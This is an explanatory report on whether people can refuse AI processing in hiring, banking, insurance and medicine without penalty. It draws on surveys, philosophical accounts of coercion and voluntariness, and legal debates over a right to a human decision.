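# Refusing AI Processing Without Penalty

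## What does it mean to refuse AI processing?

AI processing means using an AI system to evaluate a person, or to deal with that person where a human otherwise would. Employers, banks, hospitals and public offices now use AI in both ways. Some organisations let people decline AI processing, and those who do are refusers. The option to decline means little unless refusers end up no worse off for using it.

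An employer might tell a job applicant that an AI will conduct the first interview and that a human interviewer is available on request. This arrangement is opt-out, because the processing happens unless the person objects. It would be opt-in if the employer booked a human interviewer and asked whether the applicant would like to try the AI, because the processing would then happen only if the person agreed. The applicant can choose between the same two interviews in both cases, but under opt-out, an applicant who wants a human has to make the awkward request for one. The human interviewer is an example of a human alternative, which is the option of dealing with a person for someone who refuses AI processing.

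An opt-out is of little use to someone who does not know about it. Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, surveyed 1,200 US job seekers for *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026). Of those with experience of AI evaluation, 70% said that nobody had clearly told them about it beforehand, and 21% found out when the interview started. The applicant in the example, who was plainly offered an opt-out in writing, is better placed than most.

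Refusing beforehand differs from asking for human review, in which a person with power to change the result looks at an automated decision after the system has made it. Suppose the applicant sits the AI interview, gets a rejection and asks for someone to look at the recording. If the system misheard half the answers, a reviewer may catch that. But the applicant has still had to talk to a machine, and the reviewer starts from the machine's score. The Biden administration kept the two protections apart in the White House's *Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback*, a policy text of 2022. It held that people should be able to opt out in favour of a human, and should separately have a human to turn to when a system fails or when they want to contest its result. One case in the text shows how thin after-the-fact review can get. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history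 with her dog's, and the hospital wrongly denied her pain medication. She tracked down the explanation, and the doctors were still afraid to override the system. (Legal rights usually depend on a solely automated decision, one in which no human takes a meaningful part.)

Job seekers want both protections. In Greenhouse's US sample, 46% wanted the option to request a human interview, and 38% wanted to know that a human reviews the AI's evaluation before any decision. A later Greenhouse survey asked 2,832 job seekers in the US, the UK, Ireland, Australia and Germany what would make them more willing to take an AI interview. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reported that the most common answer, at 49%, was human review of the responses. Review makes an AI interview easier to accept, but it doesn't help applicants who don't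 want one. Burleigh's *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round* (2026) reports that Greenhouse's chief people officer advises employers to provide both protections.

### Three things a person may refuse

In an AI interview, the applicant talks to a machine, a model scores the answers, and the employer may invite the applicant to give the model more material, such as a link to a social media profile. A person can object to one of these without objecting to the others.

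An AI can evaluate applicants who never interact with it directly. An applicant may play a set of short computer games, one of which uses popping balloons to measure tolerance for risk, and a model trained on the firm's current staff then decides whether to recommend them. Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, interviewed researchers who had studied 4 million applications to a system of this kind from the vendor pymetrics. One of them cited a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems to filter or rank applicants. The share using AI is probably lower, since a simple rule that rejects anyone without a degree is also automated. Estimates for AI specifically are lower and vary. In *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a survey by MyPerfectResume, which sells a CV builder, 73% of employers said they use AI in hiring decisions.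 *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) cites a figure of 44% of organisations using AI in recruitment, from the CIPD, the UK's professional body for human resources.

A bank customer who opens the help window and finds a chatbot there is talking to an AI. Customer service chatbots are the most common way Americans encounter AI in finance, according to Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026). There are firmer figures for job interviews. Greenhouse found that 48% of job seekers in its five-country survey had taken an AI-led interview in the past year, and that 63% of its US sample in May 2026 had taken one at some point. The practice looks rarer among employers, as *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) reported a survey in which 21% of US organisations used generative AI for at least the initial interview. These figures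 can all be right, because a job seeker applies to many employers and needs to meet only one that uses the technology. Greenhouse's figures also include pre-recorded videos that an AI scores afterwards, which involve no conversation.

Optional data is information a person can provide but doesn't have to. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash, for example, the company behind it may use the exchange to train later models. Many AI tools collect such interactions by default, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, so users again have to act to refuse. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and that 20% use them to get medical advice. Insurers and employers that make predictions about people can also require some information and ask for more that is optional.

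People seem to distinguish between uses of AI when asked. Consumer Reports found that 70% of those who had encountered AI in a fraud alert felt positive about it, while more people felt negative than positive about chatbots. In a fraud alert, a model evaluates the customer's transactions without the customer having to chat with it. When a job is at stake, the scoring itself seems to bother people more. In Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026), the most common reason US candidates gave for abandoning a hiring process was AI-scored video with no human present, at 33%, compared with 26% for a required AI-led interview. A single "no AI" box would serve bank customers badly, because they would lose the fraud alert in order to avoid the chatbot.

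### Why people refuse

The evidence on why people refuse AI processing is uneven. Pew has the better sample, 5,119 US adults, but it asked why people do not use chatbots, which is different from why they would refuse one at a clinic's front desk. The surveys about refusal itself come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

Privacy is the best-documented reason. Among US adults who do not use chatbots, 54% told Pew that a major reason was concern about how their personal information will be used. Of all US adults, 71% expect AI to make that information less secure. CX Network's *AI could drive 37% of customer interactions by end of 2026* quotes market research in which 32% of respondents would not share personal data with AI agents. A larger share of Pew's non-users, 60%, were not interested in chatbots. Lack of interest explains why someone never opens ChatGPT, but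 we can infer little from it about what the same person would do when an employer offers an AI interview.

Fear of error comes next in Pew's figures, with 45% of non-users naming distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason. Applicants may also fear bias. US employment law flags a position when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the rate for the most-favoured group, and the researchers Smith interviewed found that many Black and Asian applicants had lost out by that measure in the pymetrics data. An applicant who knew this would have grounds to ask for a human. But job seekers in Greenhouse's US sample perceived the same rates of bias in human and AI interviewers, with 36% perceiving age bias and 27% perceiving racial or ethnic bias.

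An applicant whom a model keeps rejecting also has reason to want a human judge, even one who is no fairer. When many employers buy from the same vendor, one unfavourable score can count against an applicant at all of them. In the pymetrics data, 10% of the people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four, which the researchers found differed substantially from what independent decisions would produce. When they ran the same comparison on an earlier study of 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, the repeated rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The researchers stress that the data are observational, so they do not establish the cause.

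"Refusing" can be a slightly misleading word when someone cannot use a system, for example because of a disability, since that person declines it only in a formal sense. The White House text gives the example of software that matches signatures on postal ballots, which is less likely to work correctly for voters with mental or physical disabilities. It also notes that the law may require a human alternative as a reasonable accommodation. Systems can shut people out for other reasons too. Colorado once required unemployment claimants to verify their identity with a smartphone, with no human option readily available, and many people could not get their benefits.

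Of the reasons for refusing AI, conscience has the least survey evidence. Pew offered non-users five possible reasons, and moral objection was not among them. Worries that might lead to a refusal on principle are common. When the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI) asked about AI in 2026, 43% of respondents cited reduced human-to-human interaction and 37% cited job loss for future generations. But it is doubtful that such worries turn into refusals. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks Pew's results down by age, and the under-30s were both the most likely to expect a negative effect on society (48%) and the most likely to use chatbots (66%).

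Others just want to deal with a person. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, and 87% said it was essential for companies using generative AI to offer a way to reach a human agent. In a survey of more than 4,700 consumers that Channel Dive covered, 2% wanted to deal only with chatbots.

It is harder to say how strong this wish is. In a survey of 503 adults in the US and Canada by the research firm Metrigy (2026), 84.9% preferred a human agent, and 80.1% still did when assured that either would resolve the issue, according to Smart Customer Service's *85% of Consumers Prefer Interacting with Humans vs. AI Agents*. These figures suggest that dealing with a person matters more to customers than getting the issue resolved. Yet in *The State of Customer Experience 2026 Deep Dive #1* by Verint, which sells customer-service automation, 69% of those who preferred a human were willing to use an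 automated channel if it dealt with the whole problem. The difference in wording probably explains most of the gap, since people can prefer a human and still accept a machine that works. Similarly, in Gartner's survey, customers who were unwilling to engage with AI most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds, so a visible human alternative may reduce the number who refuse.

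### Who refuses, and what it can cost them

Estimates of how many people would refuse an AI interview range from about one in ten to more than a third, depending on the question. In Greenhouse's US sample, 38% had at some point left a hiring process because it included an AI interview. When the later five-country survey asked what people would do if they could not talk to a human at first, 36% preferred a written application only, 27% chose the AI interview and 10% would withdraw. In a poll of 1,000 full-time UK workers by the careers firm Careerminds, reported by The Global Recruiter, 11.2% said they would withdraw.

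The same poll's headline figure, that 69.1% are "uneasy" about a first interview with an AI, overstates refusal because it includes the 24.5% who said their decision would depend on the role or salary. Measures of general disapproval also overstate refusal. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* reported a YouGov poll in which 64% of Britons rejected the use of AI to filter job applications, several times the share who would walk away from an application.

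Everyone counted in these withdrawal figures gave up the job. The applicant in the running example has a better option. Greenhouse expects that most candidates would not use it, but gives no figure. Experiments in which applicants actually choose are a better guide than either prediction.

Age is the only characteristic with decent data. Chatbot use falls from 66% of US adults under 30 to 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. Verint's survey found the same pattern in customer service, where 59% of younger adults prefer AI support and up to 77% of older groups prefer a human. The pattern reflects both choice and difficulty, as 29% of Pew's non-users said a major reason was that they didn't know how to use a chatbot. The age gap may be narrowing, since Verint found that the preference for a human rose faster among 18-to-34-year-olds than among customers overall.

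Chatbot use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. The evidence on education and disability is much weaker. Gottfried and colleagues' table of chatbot use covers sex, race, age, income and party, but not education or disability. The White House text asked organisations to publish aggregate statistics on who chooses the human alternative, which would show who refuses AI processing far better than surveys of non-use can.

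If refusers are more often old, poor or disabled, any burden of refusing falls hardest on the people least able to bear it. The White House text said that people who opt out should not be "disadvantaged for that choice", but deciding when a burden amounts to a penalty requires a separate test. An organisation can formally keep the right to refuse yet make it meaningless in practice by charging refusers more, delaying them, giving them worse service or treating them with suspicion.

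## When does a cost of refusing count as a penalty?

Whether people who refuse AI processing pay a penalty depends on the baseline, meaning the situation we compare theirs with. Suppose a car insurance policy costs 100, and the insurer then introduces an AI system that monitors how people drive. The insurer could charge monitored drivers 80 and refusers 100, or it could charge monitored drivers 100 and refusers 125. Monitored drivers pay 20% less than refusers under both schemes, but refusers pay more than they did before only under the second, by 25.

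### Telling a threat from an offer

Philosophers have addressed this problem in a debate about coercion, most of which goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". A threat and an offer have the same form. A robber will harm a passer-by if and only if she keeps her valuables, and a salesman will supply a holiday if and only if the customer pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* separates them by whether the outcome the person likes less is worse than a baseline, such as what would normally happen. The robber makes a threat because people who keep their valuables don't normally come to harm. The salesman makes an offer, since a customer who doesn't pay goes without a holiday, as people who haven't paid for one normally do.

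*Coercive Offers* sets out the philosopher Hillel Steiner's way of putting this into symbols. Let *a* be how good it is for the person to accept the proposal, *b* how good it is to refuse, and *n* how good things would have been without it. The proposal is an offer if a > b = n and a threat if n > a > b. If a > n > b, it is a mixture of the two, called a throffer. For a driver who cares only about price, the 80/100 scheme is an offer, since refusing leaves things as they were. The 100/125 scheme is a threat to a driver who mildly dislikes monitoring, because accepting means paying the old price and putting up with the monitor, and refusing is worse still.

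Steiner's formula fails for people who refuse. *Coercive Offers* objects that a proposal can be an offer even when b > a. A driver who would pay 30 to avoid monitoring will turn down a discount of 20, yet the insurer has only made an unattractive offer. A simple fix is to ask only whether *b* is worse than *n*. The gap between *a* and *b* is the incentive to accept, and any amount by which *b* falls below *n* is the penalty for refusing. In money terms, the 80/100 scheme has an incentive of 20 and no penalty, while in the 100/125 scheme both are 25.

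### Choosing the baseline

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral baseline. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the slave expects a beating anyway, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, because the owner has no right to beat anyone. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, which here is the moral baseline, so the owner's proposal is a threat.

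The statistical baseline causes a similar problem for refusers because the normal price can change. If the insurer keeps the 100/125 scheme for ten years, refusers come to expect a price of 125, and the penalty seems to vanish. But if nearly everyone accepts monitoring under the 80/100 scheme, 80 becomes the normal price, and refusers seem to pay a 25% surcharge even though their bill has not changed.

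Letting refusers pick the baseline doesn't solve this, because they would pick 80. Nozick consulted preferences only when the two baselines differ. Michael Gorr, a later writer on coercion, thought preferences should decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes too many things coercive. Customers would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off people who don't pay would count as coercing them.

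The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises a different objection, from Harry Frankfurt, that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. The insurer could defend the 100/125 scheme in the same way. Perhaps its costs rose by a quarter, so it raised everyone's price to 125 and then took 20% off for monitored drivers. Refusers pay no penalty if the insurer would have charged 125 anyway, but they pay a penalty of 25 if it would have kept charging 100. The price list is the same in both cases, so the useful comparison is with what refusers would pay now if the insurer had never introduced monitoring, which fits Steiner's definition of *n*. Nobody can observe that price, so someone has to estimate it.

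Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard work on coercion, started from the moral baseline instead. On his test, a proposal is coercive if it meets two conditions:

- The proposer would make the person worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights.
- The person has no reasonable choice but to give in.

In this report, a cost of refusing is a penalty if it meets the entitlement condition. The no-reasonable-choice condition shows whether the penalty is severe enough to force people to accept AI processing. A surcharge of 25 on car insurance could be a penalty that most drivers can afford. A hospital that turned away emergency patients for refusing to talk to its chatbot would meet both conditions.

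The main objection to Wertheimer's test is that it is circular. If we want to know whether refusers have a right to the old price, it doesn't help to ask whether charging them 125 violates their rights. The legal scholar Kathleen Sullivan found the same difficulty in disputes over government benefits. Her *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty* (1989) discusses US Supreme Court rulings on public insurance that covered childbirth but not abortion. The Court held that this was not a "penalty", only a "refusal to fund protected activity". Sullivan replied that the exclusion left poor women worse off if the baseline was funding for all medical needs, but not if the baseline was no funding. She argued that where nobody is owed a benefit, there is no baseline from which to measure coercion.

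Wertheimer accepted that different disputes call for different baselines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. For refusals of AI processing, the best starting point is usually what would have happened without the AI, because people can estimate that without first agreeing about rights. This baseline fails when the old service was unjust. An office that had always wrongly turned away disabled claimants would still be unfair if it treated people who refuse AI the same way. In such cases we need the moral baseline, even if people disagree about it.

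### Is agreement voluntary?

A cost that falls on refusers also puts pressure on everyone else to agree. Serena Olsaretti's account of voluntary choice, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, is about that pressure. She holds that people are not responsible for a choice they make because they have no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard of well-being. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, gives the exact test, which is that a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes that her alternatives are unacceptable. Going without food, water or shelter would be an unacceptable alternative.

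The reason for the choice matters more than the number of options. Colburn (2008), in a paper also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, repeats two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy is free to leave her city but stays because the surrounding desert would kill her, so her choice is not voluntary. Wendy can't leave hers because of a fence, but she is happy there and stays voluntarily. An applicant who likes AI interviews is in Wendy's position, even if the employer offers no other kind.

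A false belief about the consequences of refusing can also make agreement non-voluntary. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. The gun is empty, but she still acts non-voluntarily. An applicant who can't pay for food without the job may agree to an AI interview because she wrongly thinks that asking for a human means rejection. Her agreement is non-voluntary even though the employer would not have penalised her. The employer could have prevented this by telling applicants what happens to people who decline.

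Most penalties will not make agreement non-voluntary. Colburn argues that an option is unacceptable only if it involves a loss we could not reasonably expect someone to bear. We must also judge each option on its own merits, so a very attractive AI service can't make the human alternative unacceptable by comparison. A driver who accepts monitoring to save 25 normally does so voluntarily, even if losing the 25 by refusing counts as a penalty.

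Critics of this account object that it can classify a choice as forced when nobody has used force. Anthony de Jasay raised this objection in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*. In an example from the philosopher Gordon Barnes, quoted by Bornschein, you are lost in a desert and a stranger who knows the way out lets you follow. You have no acceptable alternative, but the stranger has done nothing unjust. Olsaretti answered that the stranger would act unjustly by first making you agree to ten years' work at subsistence wages, because the stranger would then be intentionally contributing to a forced choice. A clinic that offers an AI diagnosis where there is no doctor is like Barnes's stranger. If it also required patients to let it train models on their records, it would be closer to the stranger who demands ten years' work.

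Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about whether moral objections to the alternatives can make a choice non-voluntary. Colburn counts only harm to the person's own interests, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own. If moral objections also counted, Colburn argues, someone who rescues a drowning baby because no other course is morally acceptable would be acting non-voluntarily. Olsaretti finds this unconvincing and would count moral objections. The disagreement could affect who should bear the cost when someone refuses AI on principle, because it is harder to say that she chose the cost if she had no morally acceptable alternative to refusing.

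### Five kinds of cost

An organisation imposes a cost when it denies a service to people who refuse AI processing or charges them extra. Refusing can also involve friction, such as time, effort, waiting or embarrassment. The human alternative may be worse than the AI service, or someone may infer something bad about a person from their refusal. Other costs follow from the choice itself, without anyone imposing them. For example, a patient who declines a more accurate diagnostic tool gets a less accurate diagnosis.

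| Cost of refusing | Expected course without the AI (Nozick) | Entitlement (Wertheimer) | Acceptable alternative (Olsaretti) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed denial or surcharge | Penalty if the service or lower price would have been available | Penalty if the refuser has a right to it | Agreement is non-voluntary only if refusing threatens a basic need |
| Friction | Penalty if reaching a human would have been easier | Penalty if it exceeds what the organisation may fairly ask | Rarely matters, except in cases such as urgent care |
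| Worse human alternative | Penalty if the human service would have been better | Penalty if it falls below the standard owed | Matters if the service is dangerously poor |
| Adverse inference | Penalty, since there would have been no refusal to judge | Disputed if the inference is right on average | Matters if it costs the person something essential |
| Inherent cost | No penalty | Usually no penalty | Can make agreement non-voluntary if refusing is dangerous |

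The hardest distinction is between inherent and imposed costs, because an organisation can define its service to suit itself. An employer might say that an AI interview is simply part of applying. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (Steel and Wendler, 2022) examines the same problem in clinical trials. Some conditions only describe what taking part means, such as receiving the study drug, while others are extra requirements. But researchers could write "participants must wash researchers' cars" into the protocol, which would make car-washing part of the trial by definition.

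Steel and Wendler doubt that scientific necessity can separate acceptable conditions from penalties. Trials fix appointment times only to contain costs, and few people would object. They propose asking whether a condition helps to meet the ethical requirements of research, which include its value to society.

To judge whether a cost of refusing AI processing is a penalty, it helps to ask whether the cost would remain if the organisation did its best for refusers. A patient who declines an AI diagnostic tool can't expect its accuracy. But if the clinic sends refusers to its least experienced doctors, it imposes the extra errors on them.

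### When the refusers' price rises

The 80/100 scheme may not stay harmless. Suppose the insurer has 100 drivers and aims only to break even. Fifty are careful and cost it 80 each, and fifty are risky and cost it 120 each, so the old price was 100. Forty of the careful drivers now accept monitoring and pay 80. The other 60 drivers cost the insurer 6,800 in total, or about 113 each. If it kept charging them 100, it would lose 800. To break even, it has to raise the price for refusers to about 113, even if no one intends to punish refusal.

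Without monitoring, all 60 would have paid 100, so by that baseline each pays a penalty of 13. The insurer might reply that careful drivers had been subsidising risky ones, who were never entitled to the subsidy. If drivers are entitled only to a price that reflects their own costs, the risky drivers still pay 7 too little and have no complaint. The ten careful refusers pay 33 too much, up from 20. They lose out on either baseline because the insurer groups them with risky drivers it can't tell them apart from.

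The insurer could keep the refusers' price at 100 by recovering the missing 800 from the forty monitored drivers, but that would add 20 to each of their bills and wipe out the discount. If monitoring only sorts drivers and doesn't reduce accidents or other costs, either the refusers or the insurer must pay for the discount. So when an organisation says its discount costs refusers nothing, we should ask what savings pay for it.

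### Three hard cases

Suppose callers to a bank used to wait four minutes for a person. Now an AI answers at once, few staff remain, and callers who refuse the AI wait 40 minutes for a person, 36 minutes longer than under the old service. The bank may not have meant to discourage them. In the standard mathematical model of a call centre, cutting both callers and staff by nine-tenths makes the average wait more than ten times longer, because a small team copes less well with a rush of calls.

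Even so, the bank can't treat its reduced staffing as a neutral baseline. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute islander while preventing anyone from building a boat. He argued that the offer should be compared with the islander's position without that interference. Cutting staff is much milder, but it also removes the better option. The 36 minutes are therefore a penalty, though how much of it the bank must remove depends partly on cost. Steel and Wendler make a similar allowance for trials, which don't have to staff dozens of sites around the clock. The penalty is harder to escape if other banks also cut staff. Sullivan similarly argued that governments' conditions on benefits have more power when private alternatives have disappeared.

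When an AI service is free and the human alternative is not, whether the fee is a penalty usually depends on what the provider would have charged without the AI. If a tax adviser adds a free chatbot and keeps charging the same fee for a consultation, people who refuse the chatbot are no worse off than before. If consultations used to be free, the new fee is a surcharge for refusing, unless the adviser would have started charging anyway. A new firm has no earlier price, so we have to estimate what it would have charged without the chatbot. A fee well above the cost of the human's time would suggest that the firm is charging people for refusing. At a public office, people may have a right to free human help regardless of what the office charged before.

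An offer can also make someone worse off even when the price and the service stay the same. According to a teaching note from Pomona College, Gerald Dworkin rejects the common assumption that an extra option can't hurt because anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it. In "Is More Choice Better than Less?", he gives the example of a night cashier who is better off unable to open the safe, because being able to open it would make the cashier a target for robbers. The economist Thomas Schelling had found the same effect in bargaining, where a union leader with no power to accept a pay cut may get a better deal.

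David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* argues that offering euthanasia can harm patients who would never choose it. Once it is offered, staying alive becomes a patient's choice, and other people can ask her to justify it. Velleman assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so the harm comes from having the choice at all. A dinner invitation has the same effect on a small scale. Someone who would rather not come could have stayed away without explanation, but once invited, she has to refuse.

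When an employer starts offering AI interviews, an applicant who would once have met a human interviewer automatically has to turn the AI down to get the same interview, and may have to say why. By Steiner's definition of *n*, she is slightly worse off than if the employer had never made the offer. Under Wertheimer's test, she probably has no complaint, since it is hard to see how she could have a right not to receive an offer. The offer may also send a message. Velleman notes that offering a student remedial lessons implies that the student is falling behind. Similarly, offering an older customer "a person instead" could imply that she can't manage the machine.

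Velleman's argument is much weaker for interviews than for euthanasia, because less is at stake and many applicants will welcome the choice. An employer can reduce the burden by not asking for reasons. But first asking applicants whether they want to be offered the choice doesn't avoid the problem, because they have to answer that question too.

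## Why should people be able to refuse an AI that may judge better than a human?

A patient who turns down an AI diagnosis may get a less accurate one from a doctor. If AI systems keep improving, why should anyone protect that choice, let alone make it free of penalty? Some defenders of a right to refuse say that a system can do well on average and still fail a particular person. Others argue that a machine's decision can wrong someone even when it is correct.

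### The medical case

In 2020 the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued that patients should have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. One of their reasons is that the best treatment depends partly on a patient's values, such as how much pain she would accept for a longer life. Patients often form these preferences while talking to a physician, who then helps them act on those preferences. A patient may lose this help if an AI plans her treatment, so she should be able to keep the physician.

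Ploug and Holm also gave bias and opacity as reasons to allow refusal. An AI may work worse for some groups of patients, and neither the patient nor her doctor may be able to tell why it recommended something. They also thought patients could rationally object to AI because of its possible future effects on society, such as doctors losing skills they no longer practise.

Greater accuracy would directly weaken only the argument from bias, and only if the AI became more accurate for the patient in question. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, point out that refusal can be a rational response to uncertainty when developers have barely tested a model on people like the patient. The argument from values doesn't depend on accuracy, but it applies in fewer cases. It gives a patient a reason to discuss her treatment with a doctor, but little reason to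 stop software from reading her blood test.

A reply in the same journal accepted the right to refuse but rejected the argument for it. If the right depends on having rational concerns, someone has to judge whether each patient's concerns are rational, including those that come from her religion or ideology. The reply instead based the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism, and limited it so that doctors would not have to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, the cost would not be too high, and refusal would not deprive other patients of adequate care.

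Medical law already lets patients refuse treatment for any reason. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, it is less clear whether they may refuse to let an AI analyse slides of their tissue, because the law traditionally leaves the choice of tests to professionals.

Ploug and Holm have since defended other rights. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2022), they argued for a second opinion that need not come from a physician. A 2025 commentary led by Ploug added rights to an explanation and to give or withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's summary, *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. A second opinion doesn't replace refusal, since the patient gets it after the AI has assessed her. In lecture slides, Holm (2024) lists "human only" care as a separate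 right.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The best-developed arguments from dignity concern courts. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) asks what would be missing if AI replaced appellate judges, even if its decisions were legally sound. His premise is that the law should respect people's rational autonomy, meaning their ability to weigh reasons and act on them. He argues that an AI judge would undermine this respect in three ways.

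The first problem is that the AI's decision may have no adequate explanation, or only one that is too technical for the person to follow. Even a clear explanation may fail to justify the decision. Researchers found that a model trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the picture, which explained its answers but did not justify calling an animal a wolf. An AI could also write a sound legal justification that had nothing to do with how it reached its decision.

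Tasioulas's point about answerability would remain even if engineers solved all this. A human judge commits herself to following the law and takes responsibility for her decision in each case, whereas an AI can't make commitments. Its designers are responsible for the system as a whole, but he considers that responsibility more distant than a judge's to the person in front of her. Courts also involve reciprocity, in that litigants offer reasons and the judge uses the same human capacity to weigh them and reply.

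One objection is that human judges are opaque too, and often rationalise decisions after making them. Tasioulas replies that human judges could at least meet these ideals, so we can hope that they will. That is a good reason to improve human decisions, but it does little to help a claimant whose official spends two minutes on her file.

It is also unclear how far the argument extends beyond courts. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), Tasioulas suggested that accuracy may be all-important in diagnosing cancer but not in sentencing criminals. He asked whether ranking job applicants by machine is disrespectful, but did not settle the question. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka extends the argument to medicine. She holds that someone denied cover for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for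 her, even if an AI would decide correctly.

Tasioulas and Susienka may disagree less than they seem to, because a diagnosis is a finding of fact, whereas an insurer that refuses cover is deciding how to treat someone. Similarly, an employer might let an AI transcribe an interview and still owe the applicant a human decision about whether to reject her.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue from democratic equality that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant, but an AI could not, so they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They want a reason that would still hold if machines judged better than humans, because they expect the claim that humans catch machines' errors to "wear thin as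 technology evolves".

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the purpose is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would never accept themselves, legislators could perhaps forbid an AI from imposing them. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that one of the ends is mercy, which cannot be automated even in principle. But mercy is a weak basis for an individual right, because nobody is entitled to it.

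### The case for a better machine instead

The legal scholar Aziz Huq makes the most thorough case against this right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers government decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, where officials make many similar predictions and have plenty of past data. He excludes decisions with an ethical component, which he thinks machines can't make. For the rest, he argues that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that has sound training data and respects due process, privacy and equality.

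His first argument is about accuracy. In one study he cites, 20% of the domestic violence defendants whom judges released were repeat offenders, and machine-led decisions could have halved that share. US law does not entitle anyone to a correct decision, only to a process that keeps errors acceptably rare. If a machine makes fewer errors, accuracy can't justify a right to a human decision.

Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. An official who judges someone in a few minutes can humiliate or simply dislike them. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. This is a good objection to requiring a human for everyone, but it supports giving people a choice. If some people feel humiliated by officials and others by machines, an opt-out can suit both.

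The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A human corrected the mistake. Huq replies that we should judge a system by all its errors, and that human review often adds more errors than it removes. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Several studies have found that probation officers who override risk scores make the predictions less accurate.

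Human review can increase the number of errors even when the reviewers are good. Suppose a machine rejects 500 benefit claims, 20 of them wrongly, and all 500 claimants appeal to officials who are right 90% of the time. The officials approve 18 of the 20 deserving claimants, but also 48 of the 480 undeserving ones. The number of errors rises from 20 to 50.

The review is worthwhile if wrongly rejecting a claimant is more than about 2.7 times as bad as wrongly paying one, ignoring the cost of the officials' time. That seems plausible for housing assistance. For bail, wrongful release may be the worse error because, as Huq notes, it could lead to a serious violent crime.

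Huq treats the right as a right to human review of an AI's decision, so his evidence on overrides doesn't show what happens when a human decides from the start. His general point about accuracy still applies, because someone who refuses AI beforehand is subject to the human's error rate.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a review of the article in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese sides with Huq and predicts that people may eventually demand machine decisions. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) agrees that the existing European right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity. He would replace a general right to a human "in the loop" with human involvement before, after and above the loop.

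Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that the case for replacing flawed human decision-makers with machines overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of the whole system. Both are useful because an audit can reveal that a model fails a whole group, but often only the person concerned will notice that a hospital has confused her records with another patient's.

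### What refusing costs in accuracy

Temsah and colleagues describe a current medical case in which a physician treating a complex condition uses a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, to combine the patient's data and propose diagnoses. The patient asks the physician not to use it. Her review may then be slower and the synthesis of her data less complete, but she avoids the model's mistakes. These can include invented facts and missed serious conditions, and doctors may accept them because they sound plausible.

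Temsah and colleagues list how opting out affects patients' outcomes as a question for future research, so it is uncertain how much patients lose by refusing a model that judges better. If doctors with the model missed 5 diagnoses in 100 and doctors without it missed 8, refusing would lead to three more missed diagnoses per 100 refusers. The gap could widen if the model improves or doctors get out of practice. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, worried that humans might lose the skill to report on scans at all.

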